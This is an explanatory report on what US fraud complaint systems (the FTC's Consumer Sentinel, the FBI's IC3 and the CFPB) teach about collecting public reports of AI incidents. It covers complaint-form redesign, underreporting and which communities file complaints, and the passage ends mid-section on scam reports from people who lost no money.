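# Lessons from consumer fraud complaint systems for AI incident reporting

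## What are fraud complaint systems and AI incident reports?

A fraud complaint system is a service, usually run by a government, through which members of the public tell an agency that someone has cheated them or tried to. Agencies call these accounts complaints or reports. Staff sort them and store them for investigators to search, and some agencies also try to get an answer for the person who complained. An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused or contributed to harm.

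Fraud reporting is much older than AI incident reporting. The largest American fraud database has collected reports since 1997, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024. Auditors and economists have had time to measure where fraud systems fail, and their findings are useful to anyone who wants the public to be able to report harm from AI.

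### Three American systems

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, runs the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database of reports about fraud, identity theft and other consumer problems. Some reports come through the FTC's web form, and the rest come from nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, postal inspectors and companies such as Microsoft and Western Union. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, reports that consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and put their losses at $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. Fraud accounts for less than half of all reports, which totaled 6.5 million in 2024 according to the FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025). Only law enforcement bodies can search the database, which they use to spot trends, choose targets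 and build cases. The FTC does not intervene in individual disputes.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which accepts complaints about online crime, including fraud, extortion, data theft and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. What the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud accounted for 45% of the complaints (452,868) but 85% of the losses. IC3 staff group related complaints into referrals, which they send to local, state, federal or foreign police for possible investigation. According to the FBI, they can sometimes also alert a bank in time for it to freeze the victim's money.

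The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal law on financial products and takes complaints about them, including credit reports, debt collection, credit cards, bank accounts and mortgages. Only a small share of these complaints are about fraud. The CFPB's system is distinctive because it makes companies answer. A person names a company and describes the problem, and the CFPB forwards the complaint, usually within a day. The company then has 15 calendar days to reply to both the person and the agency, or 60 if it needs longer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports 6,635,400 complaints for 2025, about double the 3,187,900 in 2024 and almost nineteen times the figure for 2019. Credit reports accounted for 88% of the 2025 complaints.

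Meyer (2025), a former chief technologist of the CFPB, gives a lower figure for 2024, about 2.7 million, in *Complaints.gov*, a proposal for a national complaint website. The figure comes from the CFPB's public database, which leaves out some complaints, such as those that a company sends back because it suspects fraud.

The CFPB system still works, though in a reduced form. In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing narratives, the free-text descriptions of what happened that people include in their complaints. It still collects complaints, reviews how companies respond and shares the data with other agencies. Its future is in doubt, because Meyer wrote in December 2025 that the acting director, Russell Vought, had vowed to close the agency. In November 2026, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) described a system with more complaints and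 fewer people getting relief.

The sum of the three totals would mean very little. IC3 and the CFPB both send complaints to Sentinel, so the sum would count some complaints twice, and the agencies have no common definition of a scam. In *Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan (2026) testified to Congress for its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that no single government-wide estimate of scams or scam losses exists.

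Some other countries have tried to put the work in one place. In the United Kingdom, Report Fraud has replaced Action Fraud as the national reporting service. Australia set up a National Anti-Scam Centre inside its competition and consumer regulator, and government, police, industry and consumer groups pool data on scams there. Bagdoyan notes that the Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses from 2022 to 2023. Reported losses can also fall because people report scams at a lower rate.

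### What complaints are for

A complaint can get one person a refund or an explanation. Similar complaints together can reveal a scheme that nobody had noticed. Investigators can use complaints as evidence, agencies can turn them into public warnings, and statisticians can count them. The same form has to serve all these uses, which have quite different requirements.

Redress requires a named company and somebody with a duty to reply. Spotting patterns requires fast, detailed reports, but many of them can be bad, because a dozen accounts with the same odd feature are informative even when a hundred others are muddled or false. Prosecutors are better off with a few well-documented complaints, which is why the FBI asks people to keep their receipts and emails and to supply the bank accounts and phone numbers that the criminals used. Warnings reach the public only if somebody publishes them.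 Statistics require that the people who complain resemble the people who were harmed, or that the difference between the two groups is known. This is the hardest condition to meet, because people decide for themselves whether to complain.

Meyer gives an example of spotting a pattern in complaints. By 2023 the ten largest American banks were all using chatbots for customer service, and no complaint form in the country asked specifically about AI. But the CFPB published its complaint narratives, and a search for the word "human" found long accounts of people who could not reach one. One complainant counted 19 failed attempts over two days. A regulator could learn from these narratives that a problem existed and roughly what it looked like, but not what share of bank customers had it.

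In 2025, companies responded on time to 99.6% of the more than 5.9 million complaints that the CFPB sent them. They closed 53% of complaints with only an explanation, 37% with non-monetary relief such as a corrected credit record, and fewer than 1% with money. Over the same period, the agency was losing confidence in its complaint data. It blames this on credit repair firms that use the complaint process as a business tool, influencers who urge their followers to file, and AI tools that make it easy to produce duplicate and spurious complaints. In June 2026 the CFPB wrote that it cannot rely on complaint data as a reflection of market conditions until it fixes these problems.

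I would not take the scale of the abuse as settled.

In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud, roughly 8% of those they received. A single credit reporting agency made more than 90% of these returns. It may have received most of the fraudulent complaints, or it may have flagged complaints as suspected fraud more readily than its rivals. Either way, complaint totals are a poor guide to the market. They doubled in a year, and credit reports are unlikely to have become twice as bad in that time.

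The dispute over narratives is also about the database's purpose. The CFPB said it took the narratives down because they are unverified and one-sided, are not a representative sample, and do not always describe a violation of the law. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, replies that companies could give their side in a separate field, and that narratives were published only after the company had confirmed that the complainant was a real customer. He writes that the database was founded to inform the public and make markets more transparent, not to list proven violations.

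The two sides hardly disagree about representativeness, since Pluta does not claim that the complaints are a fair sample. Their unrepresentativeness is a good reason not to calculate rates from the narratives, but a much weaker reason to stop people from reading them. The CFPB's concern about reputations is harder to dismiss, because confirming that someone is a customer does not confirm their story, and an unchecked allegation can hurt a company that did nothing wrong.

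### AI incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, it is an incident if the patient takes it and falls ill, and a near miss if a pharmacist catches the error first.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds that most of those written for policy, including the OECD's, require actual harm, while some public databases also include near misses. The paper also lists how to count incidents as an open problem. If one faulty model harms a thousand people in the same way, it is unclear whether that is one incident or a thousand. Fraud agencies mostly avoid this question by counting complaints, but their totals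 then depend on how many victims file.

Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require companies to report certain serious AI incidents. Members of the public, such as users, victims and bystanders, can also submit reports voluntarily.

Companies and the public can notice different things. The provider, which develops or supplies the system, has logs and automatic monitors and can detect a fault across a huge number of conversations. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank with a chatbot, can also do this to a lesser degree. But both may never learn what happened to the person afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms, especially diffuse ones, will come to light only if the people affected report them. They cite a finding that humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative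 AI cloud services. This support is fairly indirect, because those were incidents in running a cloud service, and the humans may well have included the companies' own engineers.

### How far the comparison holds

Fraud and AI harm are both hard to collect reports on because the evidence is scattered. One fraud operation can take money from thousands of people who never meet, each of whom knows only a small part of what happened. Similarly, one AI model can be built into many products. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of a failure may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and app developers, none of whom can see all of them.

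Methods also change quickly in both fields. As scammers find new approaches and AI technology develops, any taxonomy (a set of categories for sorting reports) becomes outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of one designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most incidents today would fall into its "other" category. Reporting is voluntary in both fields. Most fraud victims never tell an agency, and there is no obvious reason to expect people harmed by AI systems to report more often.

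The two fields overlap. The FBI marked 22,364 of IC3's complaints in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. Fraudsters used fake profiles, cloned voices and believable videos, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. On a broad definition, these frauds are also AI incidents. The true number could be much higher, because the victim of a well-made voice clone may never realise that AI was involved.

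The comparison is weaker for the party at fault. Fraudsters hide, and many work from abroad. Much of IC3's effort goes into combining complaints to work out who is behind them, and the FTC told Congress that pursuing foreign scammers is difficult and expensive, partly because gathering evidence can require help from a foreign court, which may refuse. An AI provider is usually a known company, so a complaint can go straight to it, much as the CFPB forwards complaints to more than 4,000 financial companies. In this respect the CFPB is the closest model of the three, although it has the least to do with fraud. Sometimes, though, the person harmed can't identify the AI provider. For example, someone whose insurer denies a claim may not know that an algorithm played a part or who supplied it.

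Fraud is also deliberate, while many AI harms are not. Fraud investigators want to know who did it and whether they can prove it. When a model malfunctions, or people use it in a way its developer never expected, it matters more what went wrong and whether it will happen again. The victim can often say little about either. A defrauded person has a bank statement, but the provider or deployer holds most of the records that explain an AI failure.

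Finally, fraud agencies can measure harm in money. In 2025, IC3 received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (messages that pose as a trusted sender) and 72,984 about investment fraud. But the average loss per complaint was about $1,100 for phishing and spoofing and about $118,500 for investment fraud. An agency that set priorities by complaint counts alone would put too much effort into phishing and too little into investment fraud.

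Even in fraud, the money lost is sometimes a poor measure of harm. IC3 received 11,316 complaints in 2025 from people under 20 about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Their reported losses averaged about $115 each, which reflects almost none of the fear and shame involved. Many AI harms, such as discrimination, bad medical advice and loss of privacy, have no natural dollar value, so an agency that collected reports of them would need another way to tell grave cases from trivial ones.

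## How are fraud reports collected, and what does the form change?

The FTC, the FBI's IC3 and the CFPB all collect reports through intake forms made up of questions, menus and text boxes. Staff can easily count only what the form collected, and some people give up before finishing it. In October 2020 the FTC replaced its online form overnight, which gave two of its economists an unusually good chance to measure how a form's design affects how many people report and what they report.

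### Three forms

For an April 2025 Government Accountability Office audit, Bagdoyan and his colleagues examined what each agency asks. The FTC asks mainly about the scam, IC3 about the people and the money, and the CFPB about the company.

People who report to the FTC first pick one problem from a list of fraud schemes and other consumer problems. Separate fields cover the amount lost, the payment method and how the scammer made contact. People can also select an age range and describe what happened in their own words. People who report by phone get the same questions, according to the FTC (2021), and they also decide how much to disclose.

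IC3's form has seven steps, and the complainant describes the incident only at the fifth. The earlier steps cover contact details, payments and whatever the person knows about the suspect. Complainants must give an address, phone number and email. Once they have entered the total loss, the other questions about payments are optional, and a guide from the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime (2026) explains that those details can go in the narrative instead. IC3 no longer has a menu of crime types because most people chose the wrong one, so analysts now classify each complaint themselves.

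The CFPB asks people to choose one of 11 financial products, then an issue, then the company that should respond. They describe what happened in one text box and what they want done about it in another. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Intake Form*, a document that justifies the form to the White House budget office, people can attach files and must affirm that their account is true to the best of their knowledge. For some products, the form also asks for part or all of a Social Security number, which helps the company find the customer's records but is generally not required. Questions about age, race, household size and income are optional.

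The CFPB form has no field for the amount lost. It offers a "Fraud or Scam" option only for some products, and people who choose it can't specify the type of scam. The choices can seem arbitrary. For example, a person can report an impersonator in a complaint about telecom debt, but not in one about credit card debt or a bank account. CFPB officials told the auditors that they had deliberately avoided duplicating the FTC's fraud form, and that people can explain the rest in the narrative.

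This design is reasonable for getting an answer from a bank, which can look up the transaction. It is much worse for measuring fraud, because somebody has to read the narratives to find out how much money people lost. The other two agencies' data also have gaps. FTC officials said they could not count scams exactly because they don't ask people whether they were the victim of one. The FBI could only estimate how many of IC3's roughly 880,000 complaints in 2023 involved scams, and put the number at about 589,400.

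### What the FTC changed

*Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) describes what users told the FTC in usability tests of its old complaint site, the Complaint Assistant. One of the first screens had a notice that the FTC can't resolve individual complaints, which made many people feel they were wasting their time. Users found too many categories, several of which seemed to overlap, and worried about choosing the wrong one. The pages were crowded and the type was small. People who wanted to explain what had happened couldn't do so until the sixth of seven steps, and some filled in the earlier steps mechanically to get there.

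The new site, ReportFraud.ftc.gov, went live on October 22, 2020. After choosing a category, the person filing now had two steps. The first covered the scam and the scammer, with the narrative box on the same page, and the second covered the person filing. The menu opened with ten broad categories that each expanded into a short list, and one choice was "something else". In focus groups, people had preferred this expanding menu to a full list, but they picked the right category more often when they could see every option at once. In response, the FTC made the opening categories broader and easier to tell apart.

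Many questions appeared only when they were relevant. *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, gives the example of someone who reports an impersonator and then has to say whom the scammer pretended to be. Someone with an online shopping problem would instead be asked whether the goods or a refund had arrived.

The FTC also changed its message. The home page now had the line "Report to help fight fraud!" above a drawing of a neighbourhood, and the site used the word "reports" instead of "complaints". The warning that the FTC can't resolve individual cases moved further down the page, beside an explanation of how investigators use reports. When the FTC (2020) announced the site, its head of consumer protection, Andrew Smith, told people that every report helped protect their community.

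### How large was the effect?

A plain comparison of complaints before and after the change would be misleading, because online complaints had already been rising for a year. Grosz and Raval therefore used a regression discontinuity design, a method that looks for a sudden break at a known date. They took the daily number of complaints for 60 days on each side of October 22, fitted one straight line to the days before and another to the days after, and adjusted for the day of the week. The effect is the gap between the two lines on the day of the switch. In simplified form, the model is:

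log(complaints on a day) = constant + β × new site + trend + day of the week + noise

Here "new site" is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, the trend can have a different slope on each side, and β is the jump at the switch. The method works if nothing else that affects complaints changed abruptly on the same day. This is plausible, since the FTC had not announced the new site in advance and the amount of fraud is unlikely to change sharply in one day.

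β came out at 0.282, which Grosz and Raval report as a 28% rise in completed online complaints. Strictly, a jump of 0.282 in a logarithm is a rise of about 33%, so their figure is slightly conservative. They describe the rise as 31% on desktop computers and 26% on phones, as do Lew and Raval (2026), in *User Interaction with Digital Platforms*, a set of slides from an FTC conference. However, the study's own table of results has those two figures the other way round.

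Complaints did not rise significantly at the CFPB or the Better Business Bureau (a nonprofit that takes complaints about companies), which suggests that a wave of fraud did not cause the jump. Phone complaints to the FTC fell by about 9%, so a few callers may have switched to the website, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The number of visitors to the site did not rise either. The whole increase came from a rise of 7 percentage points in the share of visitors who completed a complaint. Together the figures imply that only about a fifth of visitors completed one before, although some of the others may have come just to look around.

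The flat visitor numbers also suggest that the FTC's launch-day press release about the site had little effect, since publicity would mainly bring in new visitors. Grosz and Raval checked 65 search terms that lead people to the site and found almost no significant changes. When the FTC publicised the site again in March 2021, online complaints rose by only 4%, which could have been chance.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In their 2023 draft, Grosz and Raval fitted curves to the data and estimated a rise of 40%. They later switched to straight lines after formally comparing the expected error of each method. Some smaller findings also changed. The draft has the largest increases among people over 70 and a drop in the share of desktop users reporting a loss, while the published version has similar increases across age groups and no change in that share. The rise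 in completed complaints is large under either method, but the findings about age and losses are too fragile to rely on.

The design estimates the jump at the moment of the switch, so it can't show whether the gain lasted or what the FTC's later outreach added. It also can't separate the effect of the simpler form from that of the appeal to protect the community, because the FTC introduced both to everyone on the same day. Showing some visitors the new form with the old message could have separated the two.

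### What the new form brought in

People filled in more of the optional fields. The share who gave their zip code rose by 9 percentage points, the share who gave their age by 13, and the share who named the company or person that cheated them by nearly 6. Grosz and Raval suspect that people skipped these questions on the old form to reach the narrative. The share who gave the scammer's location rose by less than 2 points, probably because many victims don't know it.

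The mix of complaints changed too. The FTC had also replaced its complaint categories, so Grosz and Raval could not directly compare the old totals with the new. They trained a language model to predict which new category a complaint belonged to from its narrative, and applied it to complaints from before and after the change. By this measure, telemarketing complaints rose by 66% and complaints about imposter scams by 53%, while complaints about unwanted texts and emails hardly changed. Many people receive telemarketing and imposter scam calls, but few lose money to them.

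The model assigned only 61% of test complaints to the correct group out of five, and it was trained on narratives from the new form, which read differently from the older ones. But a separate method, which grouped complaints by their wording and not by the FTC's categories, produced similar results. Of the 44 topics that grew significantly, 16 were about imposters.

From these shifts it is possible to work out what the additional complaints were like. If complaints rise by 28%, the additional ones make up about 22% of the new total. An average across all complaints therefore moves by only 22% of the difference between the additional complaints and the rest. Grosz and Raval reverse this calculation:

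average for additional complaints = old average + change in average × (1 + 0.28) / 0.28

The last part of the formula is about 4.6. For example, the share of people reporting a loss fell by 0.745 percentage points from 23.0%. Multiplying 0.745 by 4.6 gives about 3.4 points, and subtracting that from 23.0% shows that about 19.6% of the additional complainants reported a loss.

| | People who would have complained anyway | People who complained because of the redesign |
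|---|---|---|
| Imposter scams | 18% | 42% |
| Telemarketing | 7% | 22% |
| Online shopping and reviews | 10% | 13% |
| Unwanted texts and emails | 25% | 7% |
| Everything else | 40% | 16% |
| Reported a loss | 23% | 20% |
| School grade level of the writing | 9.2 | 5.0 |

The calculation also multiplies random error by 4.6, so the small gap in reported losses could easily be noise. It assumes that people who would have complained anyway wrote the same things on the new form as they would have on the old one, which is doubtful for writing level. Narratives became 36% shorter and their writing level dropped by about one school grade, which Grosz and Raval take as a sign that less sophisticated writers had begun to complain. That may be part of the reason, but newcomers alone could have shortened the typical narrative this much only if almost all of them wrote very little. More likely, everyone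 wrote less on a form where the text box came early and sat among other questions.

Some of the additional complaints would probably have reached the FTC anyway. Five of the 44 growing topics were about identity theft, such as criminals claiming unemployment benefits in someone else's name, and the FTC has a separate website for those reports. The new fraud site was easier to use and gave less space to the identity theft site's link, so victims may have filed in the wrong place. The menu also affected the complaints. On the old site, people with a car problem had to click "Other" and then "Automobile". Once car sales and repairs became a main category, words such as "vehicle" and "repair" appeared more often in the narratives.

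The FTC had also hoped to hear from groups that rarely complain, and the results were mixed. Complaints rose faster in areas where fraud victims had been less likely to report. But when race and ethnicity were estimated from complainants' names, complaints rose by 31% among white people, 27% among Black people and 24% among Latino people, so the redesign did not narrow the existing gap between these groups. Raval thinks the gap comes from alienation from public institutions and has little to do with the difficulty of the form.

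These shifts are a serious problem for anyone who uses complaints to follow trends. A website redesign made telemarketing appear to surge in October 2020, and an analyst who did not know about the redesign could easily have concluded that fraud had increased.

### Why people file too few reports

Grosz and Raval argue that fraud reports are what economists call a public good, because people benefit from them whether or not they helped to provide them. A report can help investigators stop a scammer before he reaches the next victim, but the person who files it rarely gets money back, and someone who never fell for the scam has no money to recover.

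Suppose filing a report takes time and trouble *c*, gives the person a private benefit *p*, and gives everyone else a benefit *s*. Society gains from the report whenever *p* + *s* is greater than *c*. But the person will file only if *p* + *a* is greater than *c*, where *a* is how much they care about helping others. Since *a* is usually smaller than *s*, many worthwhile reports are never filed.

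The private benefit of reporting seems to matter a good deal. In *Research Reveals How and Why a Redesigned FTC Website Increased Consumer Reporting* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, which published the study, Raval says that very few fraud victims complain unless the average loss is thousands of dollars. With the redesign, the FTC tried to reduce the effort of reporting (*c*) and increase concern for others (*a*). Either change could explain the surge in telemarketing and imposter reports, because people who have lost nothing need a reason to care about others but are also the first to give up when a form is tedious.

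The official estimate of *c* is tiny. The FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) estimates that an online fraud report takes 5.16 minutes and a phone report 8.7, and calls the cost to each person negligible. But the redesign's simpler form and better message increased completed complaints by more than a quarter, which suggests that *c* is larger. The official estimate also leaves out the effort of finding the right agency and the stress of choosing between categories that don't seem to fit.

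A CFPB complaint takes longer, at 11 minutes online and 25 by phone or mail. The agency expects 6 million complaints a year and values the time spent on them at the average wage, for a total of $35.4 million. That is about twice the $16.8 million the government spends running the system. The true cost is probably lower, because software now writes some of the complaints. In return, the person gets an answer from the company. Grosz and Raval point out that this makes the private benefit larger than at the FTC, and that an appeal to the public good might backfire at the CFPB if it drew attention away from the chance of getting money back.

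Making reports easier to file is not always an improvement. A tedious form discourages people with trivial problems, which saves staff time, but also people with serious problems who read poorly or have little time. Repeated reports also become less useful, so the ten-thousandth report of the same robocall helps much less than the tenth. Grosz and Raval found signs that a tedious form discourages both groups. They judge the additional complaints from an easier form to be useful on balance, because they alert the FTC to scams that most targets would not bother to report. They did not test whether investigators used those complaints.

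By contrast, the CFPB has made people click through three additional pages before they can complain since February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). On these pages, the CFPB tells people to dispute credit report errors with the credit reporting agency first. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) objected that the notices also appear to people complaining about a mortgage or a debt collector. The CFPB now also requires anyone who opens an online account to verify both an email address and a mobile number. It says that abuse of the system delays legitimate complaints.

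These measures affect individuals and firms differently. Verifying a phone number takes an individual a minute but is an obstacle to a firm that files thousands of complaints under other people's names. A page of warnings is more likely to deter individuals, because a firm's staff or software will learn to click past it, while someone filing for the first time may decide that they are not allowed to complain. The FTC's old site also had a discouraging message near the start, and users said it put them off.

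The economic argument applies to AI at least as strongly as to fraud. Someone who reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice can rarely expect anything in return, and most of the benefit goes to other users. The 28% figure is harder to apply to AI, because the FTC already had a steady flow of visitors and the redesign got more of them to finish. If few people have heard of an AI incident site, few will start a report there, so a better form would add few completed reports.

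## How much fraud goes unreported, and whose?

About one American fraud victim in 20 complains to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, according to a figure that both the FTC and the Government Accountability Office cite. The rate varies widely between frauds. In nine cases where an FTC economist could count both victims and complaints, it ranged from one complaint for every 2,900 victims to one for every seven. Complainants also differ from victims as a whole in where they live and how much they lost. Because of this self-selection, complaints can mislead an agency about who suffers from fraud as well as how many people do.

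### What victims tell surveyors

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone and are therefore missing from complaint databases.

Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of incidents, a share that was stable across the three surveys. Most of these complaints went to somebody who might return the money. Thirty percent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Just over 2% complained to a Better Business Bureau and less than 3% to any government body, usually the local police or a local consumer agency. Fewer than 1% contacted a state or federal authority. Together, the Better Business Bureaus and government bodies heard from 4.8% of victims.

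How often victims complained varied widely by type of fraud. Of the people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, compared with less than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. About 20% of debt-relief victims went to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. One likely reason is that some frauds are much easier to notice. Someone whose parcel never arrives knows something is wrong, while someone whose computer works may believe the repair was real.

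Surveys also have trouble measuring unnoticed fraud, because people can't describe a loss they don't know about. According to Retirement Scam Guide's *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025*, officials running a programme called Operation Level Up contacted 8,103 victims of "pig butchering", in which a criminal befriends someone online and then steers them into a fake investment. Of these victims, 77% did not know the investment was a scam. The site is anonymous, so the figure deserves some caution.

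The Justice Department estimated in 2015 that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement, Bagdoyan told Congress, compared with Anderson's 5%. The gap is wider than those two figures suggest, because nearly half of the victims in Anderson's 5% complained to a Better Business Bureau, which is not law enforcement. Without them, his figure is below 3%.

The size of the losses probably explains most of the gap. Anderson studied mass-market fraud, where losses are usually small. The FTC (2025), in its yearly report to Congress on older consumers, puts the median loss in the 2017 survey at $100 and says three-quarters of victims lost no more than about $250. The Justice Department's figure covers fraud victims in general, some of whom lost their savings and had far more reason to call the police. Anyone scaling up a complaint count would estimate about seven victims per complaint at a reporting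 rate of 15%, but about 21 at a rate of 4.8%.

Newer survey data cover fraud victims better than they cover reporting. In a 2026 survey of 1,696 American adults by AARP, an organisation for older people, 41% of those aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of younger adults. But the reporting rate that federal agencies still cite comes from data collected in 2017 or earlier. Since 2020, the losses older adults report from scams that began on social media have grown nearly ninefold, and many of those scams cost victims far more than $100.

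### Counting victims from company records

Devesh Raval, one of the two economists who studied the FTC's redesigned website, counted fraud victims without surveying them. For *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2018), FTC staff searched for completed law enforcement cases in which the authorities had the company's own customer database. Raval identified victims from these databases, including people who had never noticed the charge, and collected complaints about the same companies from Consumer Sentinel. Nine cases had both a customer database and at least 150 complaints. *Marketing Science* published the final version in 2020, with the same main conclusions.

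Dividing complaints by victims gives the complaint-to-victim ratio. MoneyNow, a fake business opportunity, had 1,801 victims and 259 complaints:

259 / 1,801 = 0.1438, or 143.8 complaints per 1,000 victims

Raval could not name the company in Case B, which had 12,311,307 victims and 4,271 complaints:

4,271 / 12,311,307 = 0.00035, or 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims

The table has all nine cases in order of complaints. The last column is a rough total, victims multiplied by average loss.

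| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (undisclosed) | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–$90 | $490 million–$1.1 billion |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 | $30–$40 | $60–$80 million |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 | $18 million |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 | $61 million |
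| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 | $110 | $8 million |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 | $2,200 | $25 million |
| PHLG (money transfers for imposter scams) | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | $500 | $1 million |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 | $5 million |
| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 | $1,600–$8,000 | $11–$54 million |

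Case B and Ideal rank highest by complaints, victims and money, so the complaint ranking has some value, but it becomes unreliable further down. SimplePure had more than twice as many victims as WinFixer and took about three times as much money, but drew fewer complaints. Guidance drew the fewest complaints, although it took at least twice as much money as MoneyNow.

Complaint counts reflect the order of the cases much better than their relative size. Case B had about 6,800 times as many victims as MoneyNow and took at least 100 times as much money, but it produced only 16 times as many complaints. If its victims had complained as often as MoneyNow's, Sentinel would have received about 1.8 million complaints about Case B.

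A smaller scheme of the same kind could easily escape notice. Suppose a company takes $60 from each of 100,000 people, or $6 million in total. At Case B's rate, it would produce about 35 complaints nationwide. A company that took the same $6 million in sums of $2,800 would have only about 2,100 victims but, at MoneyNow's rate, about 300 complaints. An investigator who ranked the two by complaints would put the second far ahead, although the first had almost 50 times as many victims.

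Raval's sample probably understates how far ratios can fall, because he included only schemes with at least 150 complaints. A scheme with Case B's ratio would have needed more than 430,000 victims to reach that minimum. However, Sentinel normally keeps complaints for only five years, so some were probably gone by the time he searched, which would make the ratios look lower than they were. PHLG is unusual because about 90% of its complaints came through Western Union and MoneyGram, which had carried the payments, rather than through a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

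### Whose complaints are missing?

Complaints per head are a misleading guide to which victims don't report fraud. A companion paper, *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2018), found higher complaint rates in heavily Black, better educated and more urban communities, and lower rates in heavily Hispanic ones. Heavily Black communities may file more complaints with Sentinel simply because they experience more fraud. In the Ideal and Platinum cases, which both involved payday loan applicants, majority-Black zip codes had well over twice the national average of victims per head.

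The complaint-to-victim ratio adjusts for this difference. In eight of the nine cases, the ratio was lower in majority-Black zip codes than in the country as a whole, by 13% to 67%. In seven cases, it was lower in majority-Hispanic zip codes, by 13% to 49%.

Income or education might have explained these gaps, so Raval built a statistical model that included them. It estimates how each characteristic of a zip code is related to its victim rate and, separately, to its complaint rate. If β_V is the coefficient for victims and β_C the coefficient for complaints, a change in the characteristic from X to Y multiplies the complaint-to-victim ratio by:

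exp((β_C − β_V) × (Y − X))

The ratio of complaints to victims stays the same when the two coefficients are equal and falls when β_C is smaller. As the Black share of a zip code's residents goes from 0% to 100%, the ratio falls by 61%, so the same number of victims produces 39 complaints instead of 100. The ratio falls by 43% for the same change in the Hispanic share, and it rises by 31% when median income doubles. Raval found no clear effect of age or college education.

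These findings are about places and may not hold for individuals, because Raval did not know the race of any complainant and few zip codes are close to 0% or 100% on either measure. Anderson, who had survey answers from individuals, found that Latinos were less likely to complain than other groups, but the differences across racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. Both results can be right, because Anderson's comparison counts complaints to anyone, including the seller, while Raval's counts only those that reached Sentinel. Victims in Black neighbourhoods may well complain to the company as often as anyone else but less often to an agency.

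Raval then tested whether victims in these areas complain less because they don't know they were defrauded or where to complain. If so, the gap should shrink when losses are large, because a person who has lost $2,000 on a business that never existed surely knows it and has a good reason to look up the right agency. Between the small-loss and large-loss cases, the gap grew from 52% to 80% for Black areas and shrank from 76% to 47% for Hispanic areas. Raval rejects the information explanation because the gap remains in both groups of cases, but the Hispanic figures are consistent with it playing some part.

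Mistrust of government is another possible explanation. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, 26% of Black respondents and 31% of Hispanic respondents said they trusted government administrators, compared with 24% of white respondents. Raval also compared complaints to government agencies with complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private. In the Ideal case, where the two received similar numbers of complaints, the gap for Black areas was 70% for government complaints and 63% for Better Business Bureau complaints. For Hispanic areas it was 58% and 74%. If mistrust of government alone explained the gap, it should have been clearly smaller for Better Business Bureau complaints. Raval acknowledges that some people may think the Better Business Bureau is a government agency, which would weaken the test.

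Raval found that in areas where 10% of residents were foreign-born, the ratio fell by 57% as the Hispanic share rose from 0% to 100%, but where half were foreign-born it rose by 52%. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from language barriers and fear of immigration enforcement, which should matter most where many residents were born abroad. The estimates are imprecise because areas with many Hispanic residents also tend to have many immigrants, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

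The remaining explanation was alienation, the feeling that society is not on your side and that a complaint will not help people like you. Only 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents to the General Social Survey said that most people can be trusted, compared with 39% of white respondents. Raval expected alienation to be strongest in poor areas, but the gap for Black areas was about the same at a median household income of $30,000 as at $100,000. He calls his evidence for this explanation limited. It rests largely on the failure of the other explanations, because he had no measure of how alienated the victims felt. If he is right, advertisements that tell people where to complain would bring in more complaints without closing the gap.

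### People who report without losing money

Many people who report a scam are not its victims. *Mixed Methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports* (DeLiema and Witt, 2021) examines a scam in which callers pretend to be from the Social Security Administration and threaten people with arrest. Sentinel received more than 303,000 reports of it between January 2018 and August 2021, and only 4% came from people who had lost money.

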